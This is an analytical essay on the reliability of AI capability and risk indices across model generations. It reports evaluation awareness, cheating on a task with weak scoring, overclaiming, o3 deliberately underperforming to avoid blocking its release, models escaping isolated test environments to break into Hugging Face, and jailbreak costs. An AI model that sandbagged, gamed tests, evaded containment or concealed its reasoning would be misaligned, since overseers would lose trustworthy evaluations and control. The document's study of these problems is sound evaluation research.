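Keeping the test questions private helps prevent leaks, but an index builder who tests a model through a company's API sends the questions to that company. Writing fresh questions of the same kind is safer. If a model does much worse on the fresh questions than on the public ones, and older models do equally well on both, the model probably saw the public questions during training.

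### Tools, budgets and task lists

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It presents the task, passes the model's actions to the test environment and manages what the model can remember. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

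If an index builder had tested the previous generation with the first harness and Astra with the second, 37 points of the difference would have come from the software, so the standard harness is the better choice for a trend. But someone planning a cyberattack would use whatever software worked best, so the higher score may be a better guide to what people can do with the model now. A fixed harness can also bias the trend, because it may suit the models its designers had in mind and hold back later ones that work differently. Index builders could publish one series with a fixed harness and another with the best harness available at the time, as long as they never mixed the two.

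A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses, which developers often let users choose. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra cost about 5% as much per task. The result could have been quite different if the models had been compared at equal cost, or if each had used as much computing as it could.

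The two models weren't scored on the same tasks either. Astra's score covered all 122, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks, a score of zero on the other nine would have lowered its overall score by 3.7 points, and a perfect score on them would have raised it by 3.7. Astra's lead would then have been between 1.8 and 9.2 points. Scoring both models on the 113 tasks they share would remove this uncertainty, although the nine missing tasks may not be typical of the rest.

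### Models that recognise a test

Newer models may respond differently to the same test under the same conditions because they recognise it. In a 2025 study, researchers from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. All nine models guessed "test" too often. Some recognised the formatting or the synthetic web pages, and the strongest named the benchmark.

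In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. If a Chinese model's safety score improved over those months, the model may have become safer, or it may have recognized the test and behaved better because of it.

OpenAI set out the problem for its own models in *How we measure alignment* (2026), a post of 3 December that led to press reports about models detecting safety tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that models get better at detecting tests with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to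 one generation may look artificial to the next, even when testers build it from real, anonymised conversations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The real-use data came from records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the reverse, that models will behave better when they know they are being watched.

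The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But recognising the test seems to have mattered less than identifying its purpose. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, possibly because it treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found experimentally that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores a long way in opposite directions.

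The variation in the gap is a bigger problem for an index than its direction. If every model did 20 points worse on the test than in real use, comparisons between generations would still be correct. But the gaps range from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so two models that both respect warnings 90% of the time in real use could score 79.8% and 52.6% on the test. The study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only roughly, so some of the variation may be noise.

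A small experiment on two successive Anthropic models shows how situational awareness can change a trend. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in a task. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Fall between versions |
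|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The line barely affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by four fifths. A builder whose test looked like a benchmark would report an improvement between the two models more than twice as large as a builder whose test didn't. The line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which reveals much of its purpose. This may explain why it had an effect when merely mentioning an evaluation had none in the OpenAI experiment.

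peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on a wider set of traps, about a third as often as the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary programming task with weak scoring it did exploit the weakness, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, an index built on the traps would show a large gain in honesty that users wouldn't notice.

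Awareness of being tested can distort capability scores too, because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could. Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that models might do this on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on their own initiative or because someone told them to. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

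*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports some direct evidence of sandbagging in OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs late in one stage of training and in 10.8% of runs by the time OpenAI released it. If a model deliberately gave wrong answers to 10.8% of the questions on a biology test, a true score of 80 would fall to about 71. Most capability tests don't give a model such an obvious reason to fail, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

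Models' ability to recognize tests may distort safety results more than capability results. During one stage of o3's training, the share of runs in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on safety tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. In an index that combines both kinds of test, the safety score could therefore become less reliable while the capability score remains about as reliable as before.

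Counting how often models mention tests can't fully solve the problem of comparing generations. In a test where o3 had a reason to falsify records, it reasoned about how it was scored or overseen in 54.9% of runs late in one stage of training but only 2.7% after release. Harmful actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had learned to leave thoughts about scoring and oversight out of its written reasoning.

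The same uncertainty affects GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in the newer model. The blogger thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra probably recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. Ordinary noise or more frequent refusals could also have lowered the scores. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found mixed results. An index that used only OpenAI's tests might therefore show dangerous capability falling when it had risen.

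### Retesting and common questions

When a test or harness changes, the simplest remedy is to run the new version on the old models. The builder can then compare both generations under the same conditions, without a formula to connect two sets of results. But rerunning tests costs money, and companies withdraw old models. Open-weight models are easier to keep, so they are useful as permanent reference points.

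Retesting old models is informative only if they can do some of the new tasks. If two old models both score zero, the test can't show which is better or how far behind they are. Retesting also doesn't help with evaluation awareness, because an old model that didn't recognise the test last year won't recognise it this year. To correct for evaluation awareness, an index builder would need evidence of how each model behaves in real use, which mostly only the developers have. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use, and index builders could ask every developer to publish that gap.

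Another remedy is to keep some of the old questions in the new test. Suppose both versions share 20 questions, on which the old models average 50% and the new ones 70%. The builder then knows that the new models are better, and can use the difference to work out how much harder the rest of the new test is. School examiners have long used shared questions this way.

The method works only while the common questions stay equally difficult. If they leak, the new models do better on them, and the builder wrongly concludes that these models are much more capable. Common questions can also saturate. Builders should therefore keep them secret, spread them over different levels of difficulty and check them individually. If the new models improve by about 20 points on 19 questions and by 80 on the twentieth, the builder has a good reason to drop that question.

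### Chain-linking

When no single test has covered every model, an index builder can use a method from price indices. When a statistics office replaces its basket of goods, it records the prices of both baskets in one overlapping month. Suppose the index has risen from 100 to 110 by that month, based on the old basket. If the new basket costs €200 that month and €210 later, its price has risen 5%, so the linked index rises to 110 × 1.05 = 115.5.

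For AI models, the overlap is a model that has taken both tests. In this invented example, it is B:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Not tested |
| B | 40 | 10 |
| C | Not tested | 30 |

The price method links by ratio. C scored three times as much as B on the new test, so it gets three times B's old score:

C = 40 × (30 ÷ 10) = 120

Linking by difference adds C's lead over B instead:

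C = 40 + (30 − 10) = 60

C's linked score is six times A's if we multiply and three times A's if we add. Multiplying works for prices because zero euros means the same thing for every basket. For tests, it assumes that both have a true zero and that tripling the score on one corresponds to tripling it on the other. Here, multiplying gives C an impossible score of 120 on a test with a maximum of 100. Adding assumes that a point is worth the same on both tests, which is unlikely if the new one is much harder.

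Linking by ratio is also very sensitive to the bridging model's low score. If the new test has 50 tasks, B's score of 10 means that it completed five. One more success would raise B's score to 12 and cut C's linked score from 120 to 100. With linking by difference, the same success would lower C's linked score only from 60 to 58. With either method, each further replacement of the test adds another error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined error over four links has a standard deviation of 10 points. Builders can reduce the combined error by using several bridging models and by linking new tests directly to the original one whenever some models have taken both.

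### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who have answered different questions. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the distance between them. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI, with models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score is a logistic function, which has the shape of a stretched S:

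expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks that different models take.

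With invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 1, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Ability | Old benchmark, difficulty 0 | New benchmark, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

An increase in ability from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points on the old benchmark but 23 on the new one. The formula therefore allows for saturation, unlike a plain average. But it can't recover information that a saturated test doesn't provide. A one-point error in the score changes the estimated ability about 14 times as much when the score is 98% as when it is 50%.

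The formula also gives a third answer to the linking problem. On the new test, B's odds of success are 10 to 90 and C's are 30 to 70, so C's are 3.86 times as high. If both tests have the same slope, C's odds on the old test should be 3.86 times B's odds of 40 to 60, or 2.57 to 1. This corresponds to a score of 72, which is between the other two answers and below the maximum.

A single bridging model can't show whether the two tests have the same slope. If the old test had twice the slope of the new one, C's linked score would be 91, and if it had half the slope, the score would be 57. Retesting A on the new test would show which is right. If A scored 4, the slopes would be equal and C's linked score would be 72. If A scored 2, the new test would be steeper and C's linked score would be 59. A two-point difference in A's score would therefore change C's by 13 points, which is why one or two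 bridging models are rarely enough.

Ho and colleagues find that both models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties have risen over time. The rankings look sensible. GPT-5 is above the earlier o3, for example, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is among the harder benchmarks. But they warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most scores are on the flat lower part of the curve, where very different difficulties predict nearly the same score. The estimates should improve as better models arrive, but past values of the index may also change. A trend chart should therefore state the date of the fit and take all its values from that fit.

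Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. The index's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a percentage rise in the index is no more meaningful than a percentage rise in degrees Celsius.

The method can reveal some failures of measurement invariance. A builder can fit the formula to older and newer models separately, then compare each benchmark's estimated difficulty in the two fits. If one benchmark has become much easier relative to the others, its questions may have leaked, testers may have changed its harness, or newer models may have gained that particular skill. But if every benchmark becomes easier at once, for instance because all the testers adopt a better harness, the formula counts the whole change as a gain in ability.

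### Using an ability scale for risk

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single number can explain a model's results on every benchmark. This is a fair approximation for ordinary capability tests, whose results correlate strongly, but a poor one for risk, because capability and safeguards can move in opposite directions.

Suppose an old model correctly answers half of the questions on a dangerous-capability test and complies with half of the harmful requests it receives. Its successor gets 80% of the questions right but complies with only 20% of the requests. If the index's builder gives both tests a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the best single score for the successor is the same as for the old model. The formula then predicts 50% on both tests, which is wrong by 30 points on each. The index shows no change, although the successor is much more capable on the test and complies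 with far fewer harmful requests.

Allowing a negative slope makes the fit perfect but makes the index a worse measure of capability. A slope of −1 on the harmful requests means that models with a higher index answer fewer of them, as the successor does. Every extra refusal then counts as evidence of more capability. A third model that gets 50% of the questions right and answers 20% of the requests would have a higher index than the old model because it refuses more, even though it is no more capable.

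A better solution is to estimate separate scales for capability and safeguards, then publish both scales and the rule for combining them, such as the illustrative formula capability × (1 − safety).

Even a scale that measures only capability may miss differences that matter for risk. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol score very close together on OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, according to thezvi. Yet OpenAI decided that Astra, but not Sol, had reached its "High" threshold for AI that can improve AI. Fitting a separate capability scale for each risk domain would help, but each scale would use fewer benchmarks and be less precise.

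Safeguards are harder to fit, because the formula assumes that a test is equally difficult for every model of the same ability, and this is often untrue of jailbreaks. Once an attack becomes public, developers can train their next models to resist it, while it still works on older ones. The new models will look much safer on a fixed set of attacks, though a skilled attacker might need only an afternoon to find another. An index builder could keep the fixed set for comparison and also have experts devise new attacks on every model, recording how long they take. The experts would have to repeat this for older models that are still available, since attackers get better too.

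## Whether the reported trends are reliable

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia announced that risk indices had reached record highs in all four of its domains. For each domain, it compared the running maximum (the highest index of any model released so far) with its value a year earlier.

| Domain | Rise in a year | Other findings in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | The best scores rose on all three capability tests it cites |
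| Biological risks | 38% | Risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Knowledge scores rose slightly and refusal rates barely improved |
| Loss of control | 50% | Risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models |

These percentages depend on where zero is set on each scale, so they don't show that loss-of-control risk worsened three times as much as chemical risk. The claim that all four indices rose is more modest and easier to test.

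### What a running maximum can show

A running maximum never falls, so it can hide improvements. Suppose a developer releases three models with indices of 40, 55 and 42. The running maximum rises from 40 to 55 and stays there, so the chart doesn't show that the third model was safer than the second.

Something similar may have happened in Concordia's data. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, while it stayed low throughout in the GPT and Claude families. In cyber offence, Concordia names no family whose risk was still rising at the end of the year, yet the running maximum was up 31%. If one of the early spikes set that maximum, it would have stayed at the same level while later models in the same family became less risky.

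Noise also pushes a running maximum up. Suppose all models are equally risky and every index is pure noise, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The highest result is then, on average,

expected maximum = 50 + 10 × k

where k grows with the number of models and is 1.54 for 10 models and 2.16 for 40. The expected maximum is 65.4 for 10 models and 71.6 for 40. A builder who tested 10 models in the first year and another 30 in the second would, on average, report a rise of about 9%, although no model was riskier than any other.

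The three larger rises in Concordia's figures probably include some real change as well as noise of this kind. With the same numbers of models, a 17% rise in the expected maximum would require a standard deviation of about 24, and a 31% rise would require one of more than 100, which makes no sense for an index that averages 50. This conclusion may not hold if Concordia started with far fewer than 10 models.

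Record highs in all four domains are weaker evidence of rising risk than they seem. If 30 of the 40 models are new and all 40 are equally risky, a new model will hold the record in any one domain 75% of the time. New models will hold all four records 32% of the time if the domains are independent, and more often if scores in different domains tend to move together.

In practice, some of the differences between models are real. Suppose the models' true risks have a standard deviation of 8 and the measurement errors have one of 6, so the results have the same standard deviation of 10 as before. The highest of 40 results still averages 71.6, but the true risk of the model with that result averages only 63.8, because a model is more likely to come top if an error raised its score. A builder can correct for this by testing each record holder again and publishing the second result.

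### Whether the riskiest model is the one to watch

The main argument for using a maximum is that people who want to misuse AI can choose their model. Making nine out of ten models safe does little to prevent misuse if the tenth is just as capable and anyone can use it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request, for four leading models. FAR.AI attacked all four under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for less than $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and Grok for only $24 in its weakest domain. Stronger safeguards on the first two models would not stop an attacker with $300 from using Grok or Gemini.

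A running maximum includes models that people can no longer use, and it doesn't fall when a company reduces the danger by withdrawing its riskiest model or repairing the safeguards. This is a good reason to report the highest index among the models that people can use today.

The running maximum suits open-weight models better than closed ones, because nobody can recall released weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of its Kimi K3 on 26 July 2026, according to AI Central's newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026). An index builder could keep open-weight models such as K3 in the maximum permanently and drop closed models when companies withdraw them.

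The argument that attackers will choose the riskiest model doesn't justify using the maximum index for loss of control, because that harm can happen without anyone choosing a model. The danger depends on how many copies of each model are running and what they have access to. A widely used model with a middling index could matter more than a rarely used one with the highest index, so an average weighted by use would be more informative. Concordia's largest rise, 50%, was in loss of control, the domain where using the maximum is hardest to justify.

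### Concordia's later editions

Concordia AI changed its account of the trend twice in 2026. It first reported record highs everywhere, then in May described a split between misuse and loss of control, and in August reported a "severalfold" rise.

In the first report, the best scores on the three cyber capability tests averaged 73.2 out of 100, so even a model that scored 100 on all three would raise the average by only 37%. For the cyber index to have risen severalfold, as claimed in August, the riskiest model would need to have had much weaker safeguards than earlier record holders, or Concordia AI would need to have added tests or changed its formula. Weaker safeguards on one model would be consistent with the May report, since safeguards can improve in general while the worst case gets worse.

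The August claim that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" may be stronger than the claim about the size of the rise. Chance error could give one model a record score, but it is unlikely to push several models across a threshold. A new formula could also move them all across at once, and only Concordia AI can rule that out, by publishing scores for the same models under both the old and new formulas.

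Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a better example of how to support a trend claim. In a single study, Concordia AI compared the April and August 2026 versions with each other and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its finding that safety had improved substantially therefore doesn't depend on linking two editions of an index. However, that finding covers only one developer and about four months, and V4 Pro often recognised some of the tests.

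### Results without error ranges

Concordia's summary of its first report gives the four rises without error ranges, and the headlines of the two later updates give neither figures nor ranges. Results from a single test show how much difference an error range can make.

CyBench has 40 hacking puzzles, so a rise in the best score from 25% to 40% means solving 16 puzzles instead of 10. If the puzzles are a random sample of all similar ones, and the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about -5 to 35 percentage points. This includes zero, so the best model might not have improved on puzzles of this kind.

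Both models faced the same puzzles, so their results aren't independent, and comparing them puzzle by puzzle is more precise. If the newer model solved the same ten puzzles as the older one and six others, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance only 3% of the time. If it solved nine new puzzles but failed three that the older model had solved, the figure would be 15%. Readers could check which was the case if the builder published the results for each puzzle.

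Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, since scores also depend on how hard testers try to break a model's safeguards. V4 Pro's safety scores fell far enough under adaptive jailbreaks to suggest that a small difference in testers' effort could outweigh a year's change in an index.

Letter grades can make a small change look like a clear trend. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its index, the Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI from a C+ to a C and raised Meta from a D to a D+. OpenAI's new score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and Meta's 1.32 is 0.02 above the 1.3 that corresponds to a D+.

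If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, one reviewer changing one grade by a full letter would move the overall score by 1 ÷ 42, or 0.024, which is enough to cancel either change. Reviewers grade only the domains they know, so one reviewer's influence may be greater. The fall in xAI's grade from a D to an F is much harder to dismiss. Its score is now 0.65 and a D corresponds to 1.0, so cancelling the fall would take about fifteen such changes.

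### When the weights decide the direction

A builder with perfect measurements could still have to choose whether to report a rise or a fall. Suppose the four domain indices change as follows:

| Domain | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Biological risks | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Chemical risks | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | +5 |

Four reasonable ways of combining them give four different trends:

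| Rule | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on four domains | 42.5 | 43.75 | +1.25 |
| Equal weights, with biology and chemistry merged into one domain | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Maximum | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the domains above | 46 | 43.5 | −2.5 |

The index shows risk falling if biology gets half the weight, perhaps because a pandemic could kill the most people, but rising by a fifth if only the worst domain counts. Merging biology and chemistry quadruples the rise, though it changes none of the four scores.

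For any weighted average, the change is

20 × cyber weight + 5 × loss-of-control weight − 10 × (biology weight + chemistry weight)

The index rises if biology and chemistry together have less than a third of the weight, and falls if they have more than two thirds. Between those limits, the direction depends on how the remaining weight is divided between cyber and loss of control. If every set of weights is equally likely, the index rises in 56% of cases and falls in 44%. Cyber risk rose a lot, loss-of-control risk rose a little, and biological and chemical risk fell, so the overall direction depends on a judgment about how much weight each should have.

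All four domain indices rose in Concordia's first report, so any average of them must rise too, as long as no weight is negative. The direction of an average for the May 2026 report can depend on the weights. If misuse risk falls because of better safeguards while loss-of-control risk stays the same or grows, the builder's choice of weights can determine which way the total moves.

### Rerunning an index under other choices

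*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed a systematic way to find such problems and applied it to the UN's Technology Achievement Index, which compares how well countries create and use technology.

The first half, uncertainty analysis, measures how far the results could move. The builder lists the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the normalisation method, the weights and the list of indicators, and gives each option a probability. A computer then picks one option for every choice at random, recalculates the whole index and repeats this thousands of times. Each country ends up with a range of ranks instead of a single one. A summary measure is how far countries move on average:

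average shift in rank = sum of |new rank − original rank| ÷ number of countries

The second half, sensitivity analysis, identifies the choices that cause the movement. For each choice, the builder calculates

S = variance of E(y | choice) ÷ variance of y

where y is the result, such as a rank or an average shift in rank, and E(y | choice) is its average over all the runs that used a particular option. This is the same ratio that Paruolo and colleagues use for effective weights, except that it now applies to the builder's decisions instead of the domain scores. If S is 0.8 for the weights, settling the weights would remove 80% of the variance on average.

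The invented example is small enough to do by hand. The builder has two choices, whether to merge biology with chemistry and whether to take the mean or the maximum, and considers all options equally likely. The result of interest is the change in the index:

| | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains | +1.25 | +10 |
| Biology and chemistry merged | +5 | +10 |

The four results have a variance of 13.57. The average change is 3.125 under the mean and 10 under the maximum, and these two averages have a variance of 11.82. S for the combining rule is therefore 11.82 ÷ 13.57, or 87%. The same calculation gives about 6.5% for the list of domains. The remaining 6.5% comes from an interaction between the two choices, because merging the domains changes the result only under the mean. A second measure, the total effect, adds a choice's interactions to its own share, which gives 93.5% for the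 rule and 13% for the list. Given these figures, a builder would spend more time defending the combining rule than the list of domains.

To test a trend, the builder should use the same weights and other options for both years in each run, because a change of weights between the years would look like a change in risk. The builder can then report the share of runs in which the index rose and the range of changes.

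The method needs no new tests because it recalculates an index from existing results. However, the builder decides which alternatives are reasonable, and trying only mild ones will produce a reassuringly narrow range. The method also can't detect an error that affects every version of the index, such as newer models behaving better because they recognise the tests.

### Two reports from Shanghai

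Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published two assessments of frontier risks, in July 2025 and February 2026. Neither calculates a composite index.

The July 2025 report sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine use with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. All the models were in the green or yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or for AI research that escapes human control, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. These results describe risk at one time and don't establish a trend.

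The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, does compare generations, claiming that reasoning models are more persuasive than earlier models. If the laboratory gave both groups the same persuasion test, this comparison avoids the problem of changing tests. It still can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes developers made in the meantime.

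Comparing the two reports with each other is much less reliable. AI45Lab, the laboratory's project page, calls the new version an incremental update, but the tests changed considerably:

| Area | What the February 2026 report added |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 17 new, more complex scenarios |
| Persuasion | Tests of newly released models persuading other models |
| Deception | Experiments on models trained with contaminated data |
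| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | A scenario with limited computing resources |

Unless the laboratory also runs last year's models on these tests, readers can't tell a change in the models from a change in the tests. The update also leaves out two of the project's seven areas (biological and chemical risks, and collusion between agents), so readers can't use the two reports to tell how those risks changed.

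The new tests are probably an improvement, because they use agents with memory and tools, which are closer to how people now use AI. A laboratory that kept last year's tests to preserve the trend would be measuring an outdated danger. AI45Lab recommends regular re-evaluation and "versioned assessments". If it also reran a few old tests in each version, readers could follow at least part of the trend.

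### A doubling time that nearly halved

The UK AI Security Institute originally estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. It later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Task length has a true zero, so growth rates are meaningful here in a way that a percentage rise in Concordia's index is not. In a year, tasks get 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second:

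growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The gap between the two projections widens quickly. Starting from one hour, the first rate gives 8 hours after two years and the second about 34. A government that planned its cyber defences around the first estimate would have been badly unprepared if the second was right.

The revision may mean that progress sped up, but a single model can also change a doubling time substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report draws on research on more than 30 systems over two years, but it charts the best result so far, so relatively few models determine the shape of the line.

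Suppose five record-setting models come out six months apart. The first four complete tasks of 10, 17, 28 and 48 minutes, which fits a doubling time of eight months, so the fifth should reach 80 minutes. If it reaches 240 instead, the best-fitting doubling time for all five falls to 5.6 months. One model with an unusually good harness or a larger computing budget could cause a change of that size. For the doubling time to fall to 4.7 months, the fifth model would have to reach about 500 minutes, six times the prediction. A revision as large as the Institute's is therefore more likely to reflect several fast-improving models, or a change of method, than one slightly lucky result.

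Even an accurate doubling time describes only past progress, which may not continue at the same rate. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 could "plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically". An index builder who publishes a doubling time should give a range for it, show how it changes when the newest model is left out, and keep earlier estimates available so readers can check how accurate they were.

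### The incidents of 2026

If an index measures risk, models with higher scores should cause more harm later. Concordia's index appears to have failed this test in July 2026. Concordia's first report had found consistently low risk in every domain for the GPT and Claude families. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests.

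According to AI Central, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and used publicly exposed login details to get into the company's live systems. OpenAI called it the first confirmed case of a model carrying out a real cyberattack autonomously. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

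At face value, this is worse for the index than an ordinary miss. If two of the 15 developers Concordia covered had such an incident at random, the chance that they would be the two with consistently low ratings is 1 in 105. Someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that a low index was a sign of danger.

But the developers with reported incidents aren't a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, run many cyber tests and disclosed what went wrong. Another developer might have had no incident because its models were too weak to break out, or might have had one and not disclosed it. A fair comparison would need the number of test runs and incidents from all 15 developers.

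The models were also newer. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026, while the newest models named in Concordia's summary are from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rating for one generation is not a forecast for the next, although readers might easily take a "consistently low" rating for a model family as one.

Some safeguards were also off during the tests, while the index gives models credit for their safeguards. A model could have a low index because it refuses to help hackers, yet still be capable of an attack once testers remove the refusals. FAR.AI's results suggest that Concordia may have been right about misuse, since the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up best against jailbreaks in the month of the disclosures.

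For the same reasons, the incidents don't support the index. Serious loss-of-control incidents did follow a 50% rise in its running maximum for loss of control, but Concordia singled out xAI's Grok for that rise, and the incidents involved other developers' models. An index that rises every year will also have risen before almost any incident, so a rise counts as a correct prediction only if the index also identifies which models are dangerous or how often incidents will occur.

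METR came closer than Concordia's 2025 index to describing the danger beforehand. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This isn't quite what happened in July, and "plausibly" is too vague to count as a prediction. METR also had access to newer models and confidential information, so the comparison doesn't show that written judgements are better than scores.

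Testing whether a model can complete a real attack would give a more direct warning than the tests in Concordia AI's first report. By November 2026, Concordia was reporting on this ability. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. If a later version can, and incidents follow, that test will deserve more weight in the index.

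Anthropic has also published the kind of figure needed for a proper check. It found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 21 per million. With so few incidents, the 95% range runs from roughly 4 to 62 per million. The rate also applies only to test runs, many of which may have had no route to the internet. An index builder could publish a prediction for the next generation of models and compare it with the next review. But a single review of the same size would settle little. Even if it found no incidents, the drop could be due to chance. If two equally risky generations had three incidents between them, there would be a one in eight chance that all three came from the earlier generation.
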